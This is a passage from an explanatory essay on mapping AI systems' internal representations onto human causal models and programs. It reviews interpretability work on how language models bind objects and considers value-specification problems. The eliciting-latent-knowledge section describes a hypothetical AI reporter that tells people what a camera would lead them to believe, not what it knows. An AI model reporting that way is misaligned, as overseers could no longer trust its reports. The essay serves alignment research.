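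One remedy is to give the controller's model a fixed number of numbered slots, say 20, any of which can be empty. A cap like this made little difference to inference about the urn. An abstraction map may require a cap anyway, because every state of the human model must correspond to some state of the AI system, and a system with 20 slots has no state that corresponds to 21 aircraft.

The theory itself does not need a cap. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly going through it and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Their causal model has infinitely many variables, so it can handle lists of any length, and each variable has an extra value that means "not in use". To sort five numbers, we put them in the first five input variables and set the rest to "not in use". They then simplify the model in stages, first dropping the individual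 comparisons and ending with a model that only relates the original list to the sorted one.

The target of an abstraction map can therefore have an infinite list of variables. The better-behaved programs match causal models of this kind, so the definition does not exclude them as targets. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise include Python programs and Turing machines among the models a physical system might implement. In a Turing machine, the variables are the cells of the tape, and we intervene by holding a cell at some symbol.

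However, neither a cap nor an infinite list solves the binding problem. Bubble sort avoids it because its variables are places in the list, such as "third from the left", rather than the numbers that move between them. We can do the same for aircraft if both models number them in order of detection, so that slot A maps perfectly onto "the aircraft detected first". But the controller doesn't care which aircraft the system detected first, and an instruction to keep that one away from a storm would protect P on one day and Q on another.

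The second remedy is to keep only symmetric summaries. These are enough for some important rules, such as never letting two aircraft come within 5 km of each other, but not for a case where aircraft P has a sick passenger and should land first.

The value of one summary can also limit the value of another. Beckers and Halpern describe a square grid of 10,000 black or white pixels. The coarse model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so if 4,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 1,500 in the left half must be too. Because setting one count restricts the other, Beckers and Halpern allow only interventions that set both. Similarly, if two aircraft are on the same approach path and both are within 30 km of the runway, they can't be 40 km apart. A human model with several summaries of the same objects will contain combinations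 of values that nobody could bring about.

### Looking up the aircraft first

A programmer who wanted to move P would read the tag and then change whichever slot P is in. An abstraction map can use the same rule. P's distance is the value in slot A if the tag is P and the value in slot B if the tag is Q, and the reverse holds for Q's distance. This is an ordinary function of the system's state. The matching intervention is unusual because it has to find P's slot, write 50 there and leave the other slot unchanged.

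Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover operations like this, which they call interventionals. An ordinary intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value, whereas the result of an interventional can depend on the value the equation would have given. In one of their examples, an interventional sets a single digit of a number. Setting the tens digit to 7 turns 4,312 into 4,372 and 85 into 75.

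A set of such operations is well behaved if its members combine as ordinary interventions do. Operations on different variables must give the same result in either order, and when two operations target the same variable, the second must override the first. Moving P and moving Q meet both conditions.

The map then has two steps. The first converts the tag and the two slots into the tag, P's distance and Q's distance. Geiger and colleagues call this a bijective translation, because we can always convert back. Each aircraft now has its own variable, so the second step can apply constructive abstraction as usual. This completely solves the problem for the two aircraft. The rule also stays short as the number of aircraft grows. A system could detect ten aircraft in about 3.6 million orders, and "find the slot with this tag" covers them all.

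We have to know that the tag exists and handle it carefully. If P came first and we change the tag to Q without also swapping the contents of the slots, P moves from 20 to 35 km and Q from 35 to 20. A researcher who did not recognize the tag might conclude that this one value controls the positions of both aircraft.

The bigger problem is that looking up P's distance requires a non-linear map, and researchers who use one can find structure that isn't there. Researchers who study neural networks usually look for linear maps, in which each new quantity is a fixed weighted sum of the old ones. No such sum can look up P's distance, because it would need a weight of 1 on slot A and 0 on slot B when the tag is P, and the opposite weights when the tag is Q.

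### A separate map for each situation

We can avoid the lookup by grouping the system's runs by which aircraft came first and using a different map for each group. Within each group the clusters are fixed, and linear methods are enough. This also fits the idea that people build a new small graph for each occasion.

Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, study models that can produce many such graphs. Like Griffiths and Tenenbaum's theory of blickets, these models have one rule for each kind of property, such as whether a car brakes, and yield an ordinary SCM once somebody lists the objects in a traffic scene and their relations.

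A model can be right about every scene we have checked and still be wrong about the next one. Suppose a car should brake if any of the signals controlling it shows "walk", while under a rival rule it should brake if an odd number of them do. If every car we have observed has at most one signal, the two rules agree on all of them. In Ejaz and Bareinboim's example, drivers do the opposite of what the rule requires 20 percent of the time. So if a car has two signals that both show "walk" and nobody is crossing, it brakes with a probability of 80 percent under the first rule and 20 percent under the second.

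Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that, without further assumptions, no amount of observing some combinations of objects determines what will happen with a new combination. They solve this problem by assuming a graph of which properties can affect which others and requiring it to hold in every scene.

Their theorem is about learning causal models, but separate abstraction maps have a similar weakness. The rule "slot A is P" passes every test in which P comes first, but those tests don't show what to do when Q comes first or a third aircraft appears.

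Separate maps also aren't enough to answer questions that compare one situation with another. Suppose the system detected P first, and we ask whether it would have sent P the same instruction if it had detected Q first. What happened falls under one map, and what would have happened falls under the other. To answer the question, we need to know that slot A under the first map and slot B under the second hold the same aircraft, which is the information the lookup rule contains.

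### Matching runs to traces

The remaining remedy is to match whole runs instead of individual variables. A program's trace contains P's distance at 10:05 only if P exists in that run, so we don't have to list the possible entries beforehand. We would turn each run of the AI system into a trace of the human program, adding entries for an aircraft when the system first detects it.

The nearest theory comes from research on checking software. Holtzen, Millstein and Van den Broeck (2017), in *Probabilistic Program Abstractions*, replace a detailed program with a simpler one that keeps track only of the answers to certain yes-or-no questions. In one example, the detailed program picks a number *a* at random between 0 and 10. It then picks *b* between 0 and 10 if *a* was below 5, and between 0 and 20 otherwise. Finally, it picks *c* in the same way, depending on *b*. To find the chance that *c*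 is below 5, we can use this program instead:

```
a is below 5:  yes with chance 1/2
b is below 5:  yes with chance 1/2 if a is, otherwise 1/4
c is below 5:  yes with chance 1/2 if b is, otherwise 1/4
```

The chance that *b* is below 5 is 3/8, so the chance that *c* is below 5 is 3/8 × 1/2 + 5/8 × 1/4 = 11/32. The detailed program gives exactly the same probability. For the aircraft, the questions might include whether P is within 30 km and whether the system has issued a warning.

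Holtzen and colleagues' general guarantee is much weaker. They call an abstraction sound if every outcome the detailed program can produce has a probability above zero in the simpler one. If we changed every 1/2 in the example to 1/1000, the abstraction would still be sound. Soundness is useful for ruling out outcomes, because if the simpler program can never reach a collision, neither can the detailed one. But if both programs can reach a collision, soundness does not determine how likely it is.

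The method is also less open-ended than a trace, because it starts from a fixed set of yes-or-no questions and so gives the simpler program a fixed list of variables. Holtzen and colleagues left programs with loops to future work, and a program that tracks aircraft for an unknown length of time would normally need a loop.

Soundness also doesn't guarantee correct predictions about interventions. Suppose that fog makes both P and Q slow down in the detailed program. In a simpler program, fog makes P slow down, and Q slows down because P does. The two programs produce the same outcomes with fog and without it, so the simpler one is a sound abstraction of the detailed one. But if we order P to keep its speed in fog, Q still slows down in the detailed program and doesn't in the simpler one. A controller who relied on the simpler program would therefore misjudge the gap between the two aircraft.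 Holtzen and colleagues' method simplifies a program line by line, which would normally preserve the original causes, but their definition of soundness doesn't require those causes to be preserved.

To turn the matching of traces into causal abstraction, we would also have to require that changing the AI system and then converting its run into a trace gives the same result as making the matching change to the human program and running it. We could change the program by holding a value fixed while it runs. We would also need to match the system's outside variables with the program's random choices, or the two could give different counterfactuals. The hardest interventions to match are those that change which objects exist. If we set the number of aircraft to three, the program draws a position for the third, and the AI system needs an operation that adds an aircraft in the same way.

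Several parts of such a theory exist. Geiger and colleagues' 2023 definitions allow infinite lists of variables and operations that look up their target, but leave out probability. *Relational Structural Causal Models* covers changing sets of objects. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) uses category theory, a general mathematics of structures and the maps between them, to unify several definitions of causal abstraction. It covers probability and cases where interventions on the two models do not correspond one to one. But there seems to be no established definition of causal abstraction whose target is a probabilistic program that creates objects as it runs.

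### Maps that fit anything

Psychologists give children and animals a task with two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. The natural method is to check the first pair, check the second, and compare the results.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that solves this task differently. One part checks whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer from all four objects at once. No part checks the second pair on its own. We can still define "the second pair matches" as "the result for the first pair is the same as the final answer", which is always correct. With this translation, the circuit counts as using the natural method. But to change its result for the first pair, we have to rewire part of the circuit, because changing a single value isn't enough. A natural objection is that the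 second pair is checked by our definition rather than by the circuit.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a translation of this kind is nearly always available. Take any neural network and any algorithm that give the same answers. Under fairly mild conditions, there is a way to redescribe the activity in the network's layers that makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. The conditions are these:

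- One can list the possible inputs, as one can list all finite strings of text.
- No two inputs produce exactly the same activity in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer results from at least one pattern of activity.
- The network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in their proper order.

The interventions in the theorem are swaps. We run the network on one input, copy part of its redescribed activity into a run on another input, and record the answer. We then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

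A perfect map exists, roughly, because the activity in a layer identifies the input. A sufficiently flexible map can recover the input, calculate what the algorithm would have calculated by that point, and label the activity with the result. After a swap, the map can convert the new labels back into a pattern of activity that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The map therefore performs all of the algorithm's computation, which Sutter and colleagues compare to an extreme form of overfitting.

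Suppose all a system does is warn when any two aircraft are too close, and it treats P and Q alike. If the radar picture and call signs can be recovered from its activity, an unrestricted map can compute which aircraft is P and label some of the activity as P's distance. Changing this "distance" would then change the warnings as the controller's model predicts. We would wrongly conclude that the system keeps track of P, when only the map's computation identifies P.

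Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps to see whether this happens in practice. For the task with two pairs, they found maps under which small, untrained networks with random settings agreed with the natural method on more than 80 percent of swaps. In another task, a language model reads that one of two people gave something to the other and must name the recipient. Agreement reached 100 percent for untrained language models, which can't do the task. These results are even more worrying than the proof, because the theorem does not cover networks that give wrong answers.

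Using a program as the target can't worsen the problem the theorem identifies, because an unrestricted map can already fit any single algorithm. But it weakens the usual defence of allowing only linear maps, because a linear map can't look up which slot holds P. Using a separate map for each situation keeps the maps linear, but each one could fit by accident.

### Trying the map on a third aircraft

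There is some evidence that linear maps capture something the network itself contains. As one language model learned to supply the right name, the best linear map became more accurate at about the same rate, whereas the most flexible map was almost perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the tempting conclusion that the model stores the information linearly. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may add something the network lacks.

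We could instead allow any map but prefer simpler ones. For example, a map that finds the slot with a particular tag is simpler than one that reconstructs the whole radar picture. But we would have to decide how much extra complexity to accept for a given gain in accuracy. Researchers argued for years about the same tradeoff in probes, small models trained to read information out of a network's activity, and never settled it.

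In response, Geiger, Harding and Icard compare Sutter and colleagues' theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who pointed out that loose definitions of computation let a physical system implement far too much. They accept the theorem and are willing to say that a network implements any algorithm that some map fits, because such a map would in principle let us control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that such an algorithm always explains what the network does. A good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by the natural method, the child should also succeed with arrows, provided they can tell up from down.

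One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. When they trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, agreement was low. Such maps did very well on new sentences with familiar names, so testing only on held-out sentences with the same names would not have revealed the problem.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are also reassured by how hard it was to learn such maps. This is less convincing, because in the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues failed with only one of the three algorithms they tried, and more experiments suggested that their map was too small for that one.

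Testing on new cases is the best of these replies, and a program makes such tests easier to design. A graph with variables only for P and Q predicts nothing about another aircraft, R, but a program predicts what should happen when we move R, when three aircraft are on the screen, or when the system detects them in a new order. We could fit the lookup rule using only P and Q, then add R and check whether moving it changes the warnings as predicted. If the system stores each aircraft with a tag, the rule should work for R without further fitting. We would have no reason to expect this of a map that only records where P and Q tend to be.

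## Do neural networks represent objects in a form such a map could use?

The lookup rule for the two aircraft works only if the AI system stores a tag with each one. That system was imaginary, so its tags were easy to find. In a trained neural network, nobody chooses where information about each object is stored, so researchers have to find it by experiment. They have done most of this work on language models, because they can write short texts in which they know every object and its properties.

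### Swapping a state between two runs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has a long list of numbers, here called its state, which the model updates in each of several dozen layers. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model predicts the next token from the last token's state after the final layer.

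A network's state can contain information that the network never uses, so being able to read information out of a state doesn't show that it affects the answer. The standard test for this is the interchange intervention, which Sutter and colleagues used. Researchers copy a state from a run on one text into a run on another and check whether the answer changes as a human-level model of the task predicts.

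Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used such swaps to study how language models keep track of what characters in a story believe. In one text, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes hers contains. In a second text, Carla goes first and chooses tea. The right answers are "coffee" and "tea". If we copy the last token's state from the second run into the first, the new answer shows what that state contained:

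- "Coffee" means that the copied state made no difference.
- "Tea" means that it contained the answer itself.
- "Beer" means that it contained a pointer, such as "the first drink mentioned".

In Llama-3-70B, states from layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and states from after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The "beer" result is hard to explain without a pointer, because beer isn't the right answer in either text. The model apparently identifies which drink is the answer before it retrieves the word.

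The human-level model that predicted this result numbers the characters, containers and drinks in order of mention. It stores each drink with the numbers of its character and container, and answers a question by finding the drink with matching numbers. It has places for only two of each, and Prakash and colleagues did not use stories with more. When a story says that Bob can see Carla, the language model uses another pointer to bring in information about her, but with only two characters per story, Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what that information is.

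### Tags that can be exchanged

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the idea that language models tag objects. In one of their examples, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds one list of numbers, a binding ID, to the states for "Alice" and "France", and a different one to the states for "Bob" and "Thailand". When asked which city Bob lives in, the model would match Bob to the country with the same ID and output "Bangkok".

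To test this, they estimated the average difference between the two IDs, then added it to one country's state and subtracted it from the other's. In LLaMA-30B, accuracy fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent, as expected if the model now matched Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the people's IDs as well brought accuracy back to at least 97 percent. Changes of the same size in random directions had almost no effect.

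The IDs also carry over between topics to some extent. In texts with three people, IDs estimated from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71 percent accuracy on the question about capitals, compared with 88 percent for IDs estimated from texts about capitals and 33 percent for guessing. One question-answering task used a different mechanism, however.

A binding ID serves the same purpose as the aircraft's tag. Exchanging two IDs takes only addition and subtraction, so the result does not depend on an unrestricted map that can fit any algorithm to any network. But these texts had only two or three pairs, and the model confused IDs that were too similar, so it might make more errors on longer lists.

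### A list of twenty

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of 3 to 20 groups on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They designed pairs of texts in which different kinds of pointer would lead to different answers. The first text might be:

```
Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea.
What does Tim love?
```

The second text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves. After copying the last token's state from the second run into the first, we can tell from the answer which pointer the model used:

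| What the copied state points to | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The second person in the list | Jam |
| Whatever Ann loves | Ale |
| The word "pie" | Pie |

The third kind of pointer is useful because a language model processes text from left to right. When it reaches "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it hasn't processed "tea" yet, so it can't store "tea" with Tim's name. To answer "Who loves tea?", it can instead follow a pointer from "tea" back to "Tim".

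For the first and last groups, the models relied almost entirely on position. In the middle of a list of 20, position alone explained only about 20 percent of the smallest Gemma model's answers. Many of its other answers came from groups near the right position, as if the pointer were imprecise. Earlier studies could easily have missed this, because most items in a list of two or three are first or last.

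Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a human-level model that combines all three pointers. Its predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the language model's answer probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A model with only an exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all the answers as equally likely (0.50). The combined model covers only 20 positions, because two of its pointers have a separately fitted weight for each one.

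An abstraction map that included only position would pass every test on short lists, but in the middle of a long list it would change the wrong person's drink. To redirect the language model reliably, we would have to change all three pointers together. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the position pointer agree with the other main pointer, the model consistently gave the answer both pointers indicated.

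Long lists are also hard for the models themselves. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a model can be given before its recall falls halfway to chance. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, the number ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test could measure. The median was 3 for models trained with methods from before 2023 and 16 for more recent ones. In one older family, the number stayed between 3 and 6 even as model size increased 29-fold.

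The language model's recall declined gradually as the list grew, whereas a program with 20 numbered slots works perfectly up to 20 objects and then has no room for another. If we map such a model onto a program that stores every object, the map will get less accurate as we add objects, and we would need to measure how quickly.

### The same fact in two places

People and things usually have more than one property. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) generated multi-sentence texts, such as one in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they found a grid in the models' internal states for the cities, with people along one side and relations along the other. "Berlin" is in the cell for Jose, the second person, and "lives in", the second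 relation.

They could move a state around this grid by changing two quantities, each a weighted sum of the state's numbers. A city was the model's top answer when its state was in the right cell, and became less likely as they moved the state away. Changing the states in random directions had little effect. The grid resembles the tables that a Church program builds. But the texts came from templates, and the grid orders people and relations by when they first appear, so "the second person" refers to different people in different texts.

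A network can also store a property where it has little effect. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied how Qwen3-32B handles lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They could read Alice's trait from the model's states for her sentence, and also from those for Bob's, which hold the previous person's trait in a different form. Suppose the list says that Alice is funny, and we swap in states from a text in which she is tall. Replacing the states for her sentence makes the model report that someone on the list is tall, but replacing those for Bob's sentence hardly changes its answer.

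The model still uses the copy to compute who came after Alice and whether two neighbours on the list have opposite traits. An abstraction map would therefore have to put both places in the cluster for Alice's trait. If we changed only the first, the model might output that Alice is tall but still compare her with Bob as though she were not. A researcher who looked only for places where a trait can be read would find both, but would not know which questions each one affects.

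### When the contents of the boxes change

Nothing in these lists changes after it first appears, but an air traffic controller has to update their model whenever an aircraft moves. Oh and Demberg (2026) tested a simple kind of change in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*. Box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. After an instruction to swap the contents of R and S, the language model has to identify what is in R.

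Oh and Demberg found that Gemma and Llama models store the swap separately and leave the original pairs unchanged, instead of using the obvious method of updating both boxes' contents when they read about the swap. To answer the question, the models use the stored swap to get from R to S, then retrieve "sock" from the sentence where it first appeared. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly 89 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for 38 heads chosen at random. The results were similar with more boxes and a second, irrelevant swap.

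*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, mainly from experiments on CodeLlama-13B. As the model reads, it holds some information about all the objects, but this information isn't organized by box. The model combines the relevant information about a box only when it reaches a question about that box.

If our target model has a variable for what is in box R at each moment, the language model may have no corresponding state just after the swap. A time-sliced graph, which updates every variable at every step, is therefore a poor match for how these networks work. A Church program may be a better match, because it also doesn't compute a value until a question requires it. We could make the language model compute the missing values by asking about each box in a separate copy of the run. This would show what it answers when asked, but not whether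 its current output depends on those answers.

### Following variables through a program

The closest experiment to an abstraction map with a program as its target comes from Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* They trained a small network of the same general type as a language model, a transformer, to read 17-line programs and give the value of one variable. A shortened program might be:

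```
k = 2
b = 7
j = k
w = j
#w:
```

The answer is 2, which takes three steps to find: w to j, j to k, and k to 2. The line about b is a distraction. The network learned to answer more than 99.9 percent of new programs correctly.

To see how the network reached its answer, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain and copied states from that run into the original one. In most programs, the new number took effect at each successive line of the chain in a later layer, as it would if the network were following the variables. They also found separate parts of the states for numbers and for variable names. Swapping only the part for numbers changed the answer as predicted 92 percent of the time, and swapping only the part for names, 87 percent.

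The programs use 26 letters as variable names, so the list of possible variables is fixed, but chain length varies. The network was trained on chains of at most four steps but remained accurate on chains of up to 13, provided the answer was not in the first two lines. Early in training, it had learned that the answer is often the number in the first line, and it kept this shortcut after learning to follow variables. When the answer was in the first line, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. A map that treats the network as following variables is therefore accurate for most programs, but not for those where the network relies on the shortcut.

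Like the models that answer questions about boxes, this network does not keep a full record of the situation. Wu and colleagues tried to use linear methods to read the values of all the variables from a single state after each line, and got them all right only 9 percent of the time.

Linear maps can't do the aircraft lookup, but Wu and colleagues' experiments also show one way around this limit. They used linear methods and did the lookup themselves, reading each program to find the relevant line and choose which token's state to replace. This was easy because the text shows where each variable appears. A system that tracks aircraft from radar images has no such text, so we would first have to find out where it represents each aircraft.

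We also can't assume that a network uses variables just because it gives the right answers. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks to continue patterns of made-up words that follow the rule ABA or ABB. They then altered the internal state that should represent the rule and checked whether the answer switched to the one the other rule would give. It almost never did after training on 200 examples, but always did after 100,000.

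In another condition, each word always played the same role in training, either A or B. The networks trained this way were almost perfect on ordinary test questions, yet altering the state almost never switched the answer. They had apparently learned each word's usual role instead of the rule. The variety of the training data mattered much more than the design of the network, and Li and Webb report a similar pattern for binding objects to their properties. Large language models learn from extremely varied text, which may be why so many of them develop something like binding IDs.

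### Predicting what happens in a video

People seem to predict some physical events by imagining particular objects in motion. A network that predicts such events well might work the same way, but good predictions don't prove it. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. It predicts the numbers it would compute from the missing pixels, rather than the pixels themselves.

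The test comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at impossible events. The network sees two nearly identical videos, one of which shows something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Its "surprise" is the difference between what it predicted and what it computes from the next frames, and it passes if this difference is larger for the impossible video. V-JEPA was right 98 percent of the time on one set of videos, but only 66 and 62 percent on two others. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

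On the second set, a smaller version did better than untrained networks on five of the properties tested:

| Property | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported objects fall | 98% | 58% |
| Gravity | 75% | 55% |
| Hidden objects still exist | 71% | 54% |
| Objects move along continuous paths | 65% | 55% |
| Inertia | 62% | 54% |

There was no significant improvement for collisions, for solid objects passing through each other, or for objects changing colour. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the network receives too few frames per second to follow collisions. But collisions are also where we would most expect representing objects separately to matter, since the outcome depends on each object's position and speed.

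Even a perfect score would not show that the network represents each object separately, because surprise is a single number for the whole scene. The network could have learned that moving patches don't vanish without tracking which patch is which ball. A better test would use two balls. We would replace whatever seems to represent the first ball's speed with its counterpart from another run, then check whether the network predicts a different path for that ball and the same path as before for the second.

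Research on the internal representations of video networks has had mixed results so far. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) cites earlier work in which networks trained to predict physical events developed object-like representations. It also takes a step towards the test with two balls by changing a trained video network's internal states to steer the physics it represents. However, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) finds that the networks it studied spread information about motion over many dimensions instead of keeping it in a few readable variables. It contrasts them with a network trained on simulated physics, in which simple changes to the internal state corresponded to recognizable physical effects. The paper's own experiments used artificial videos of toy balls and did not cover contact or forces.

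Designers can also build separate objects into a network. *Do-JEPA* (2026) describes a video network that receives each scene already divided into object slots, and notes that its method does not recover causal variables or graphs from pixels. Slots would make an abstraction map easier to build but would not solve the binding problem.

### Longer texts and newer models

Nearly all the swaps in language models used short texts that researchers wrote for the purpose and that clearly named each object. Gur-Arieh and colleagues came closest to ordinary text by inserting irrelevant sentences between the items of their lists. The same three pointers still explained the answers when the text was ten times as long. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the pointer based on the person's name grew weaker, and position was almost useless for the first half of the list, apart from the first item. The team suggests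 this may be why language models often overlook information in the middle of long documents.

Even these texts are much simpler than the work people now give AI systems. An AI agent that edits software for hours has to track files it creates, renames and deletes, often without a sentence introducing each one. None of these experiments tested whether binding IDs or pointers still work in that setting, so they support an abstraction map for short lists and stories in the models tested, but not yet for an agent's representation of a large project.

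The swaps also require access to a model's internal states, so researchers have done them on models that anyone can download, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. For the leading commercial models, there is only indirect evidence from their answers. Bogdan and Lindsey gave several models sentences like these:

```
Alice prepares and Bob consumes food.
Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.
```

The models then had to identify, for instance, what Bob prepares. This is easy for people, but a model must connect "food" with both Alice and Bob, in different ways. Most models did well when each fact had its own sentence. With the combined sentences, Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance, and much larger open models still made regular mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading commercial models from late 2025, mostly answered correctly.

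Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these two models may bind objects to their properties in a more sophisticated way. If so, an abstraction map based on how Qwen or Llama stores objects might not fit them or the newer models released since. Only their developers, and people the developers give access to, can run the swaps that would settle this. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, but the study looked inside only the open models.

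## What would each target leave out of what people value?

Even if researchers could find where an AI system represents every person and object it tracks, the human model they translate those representations into would still limit the goals they could give the system. For example, a coach who wants nobody to get hurt needs a model that has variables for injuries and covers players who join next week.

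### Caring about things one can't see

We might try to avoid the choice by asking people which futures look good to them. Suppose an AI shows us pictures from several possible worlds and asks us to rank them. In one world, there is a genocide in a country that gets little news coverage. We would rank that world low if we knew, but the pictures may not show it. If we rank worlds low only when mass graves appear in the news, the AI may learn that we object to the coverage rather than to the genocide.

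John Wentworth uses this example in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) to argue that people's values depend on latent variables, which are quantities a person infers instead of observing directly. One such variable is whether a smiling stranger is happy. We want the stranger to actually be happy, and our believing it isn't enough. The pointers problem is to find what these variables correspond to in the world, or in another model of it.

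Ranking actions instead of pictures doesn't help much. We can't predict everything a complicated plan would do, and the plan may involve things our model can't represent, just as a medieval person's model couldn't have represented genetic engineering.

Some latent variables in a person's model correspond to nothing real, as in Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If the human model is a graph with a node for the happiness of a grandfather's ghost, no state of an accurate AI model matches any value of that node. A program can instead add up the happiness of whichever ghosts exist, which gives a definite answer of zero if there are none. But someone who sets out food for an ancestor may also care about honouring the dead, which the sum does not include.

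Wentworth models a person as a causal graph that works like a program, with parts filled in only when needed. Such a person can value the happiness of people they will never meet or even think about. To make a choice, they need to consider only the people their choice affects.

This also limits what an AI can learn by watching us. Someone who cares only about ten neighbours and someone who cares about everyone will make the same choices when those choices affect only the neighbours.

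### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible plan, and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that lets a thief replace the diamond with a fake could look just as good as one that keeps it safe.

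They therefore want to train a "reporter", an addition to the AI that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply the right answers for simple cases, where they understand everything that happens. But two very different reporters would give those answers:

- The *direct translator* works out from the AI's own model where the diamond is, and puts the answer in human terms.
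- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video.

They disagree only when the video would fool a person, and people can't supply reliable training answers for those cases.

Christiano and colleagues picture both the AI and the person as using Bayes nets. The person's net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The AI's net might have a node for each point in space, representing what is there. The direct translator would search those points for the diamond and set the person's node accordingly. They call the task of finding the right correspondence between two probabilistic models ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a model refers to.

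They acknowledge in their notes that a real person's model is richer than this, because "there isn't always a single diamond whose location is unknown", but they expect the same difficulties with a more realistic model. The simplification is reasonable for their purpose, which is to find cases where a training method fails, since a method that fails with a simple human model isn't a general solution.

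The simplification matters more if we use the human model as a target. Suppose the thief leaves a different real diamond of the same size. A search for a diamond in the vault finds one, so the node is set to "in the vault". This might satisfy an insurer, but it would not satisfy an owner who inherited the original. To represent the owner's wish, the model has to track which diamond is which.

One proposal for getting the direct translator is to penalize complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a person's whole model, while the direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the AI's model. But those rules could be very long. If the AI represents the world as physical fields, a rule for counting the people in a room must get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, and eventually to people. Using a program as the target might not help, because it may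 shorten both the translation rules, as it did for the aircraft, and the description of the human model, which would make the human simulator simpler too.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early proposal for translating an agent's goals from one model to another. The agent has a utility function, which assigns each state in its model a number for how desirable that state is. When the agent replaces its model with a better one that has different states, the old utility function no longer applies.

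In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The method searches for two maps, one from new states to old states and one back. Each can give probabilities instead of a single state. To score a pair of maps, we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of a move there, translate that result back, and compare it with the new model's prediction. We do the same in the other direction and check that the two models predict the same observations. A computer then adjusts the maps to minimize the differences.

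The best maps from ten attempts matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one. The middle cell corresponded to each of the old middle cells with a probability of about one half:

| Cell in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell it corresponds to | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

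The third row shows de Blanc's result, which matches common sense. The last row applies the same map to another goal. The middle cell gets half the value because it is equally similar to old cell 2, which was the goal, and old cell 3, which was not.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, suited to one class of models and too slow for large ones. The method also ignores the names of states and uses only their behavior. It can distinguish the two ends of the corridor because they look different. But if two people, Ann and Ben, look alike to an AI's sensors and respond in the same way to everything it can do, swapping them in the map would leave the score unchanged. A wish for Ann's welfare could then become a wish for Ben's.

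### Ten people or everyone

Fixed lists of states cause a more basic problem when a goal concerns everyone. Suppose a village has ten people when somebody writes down a wish for the welfare of everyone in it, measured from 0 to 10 for each person. As a graph, the wish needs ten welfare nodes and one for their sum:

```
value = welfare_1 + welfare_2 + ... + welfare_10
```

As a program, it needs no list of people:

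```
number of people  ~ drawn at random
welfare(person)   ~ depends on what happens to that person
value             = add up welfare(person) for everyone who exists
```

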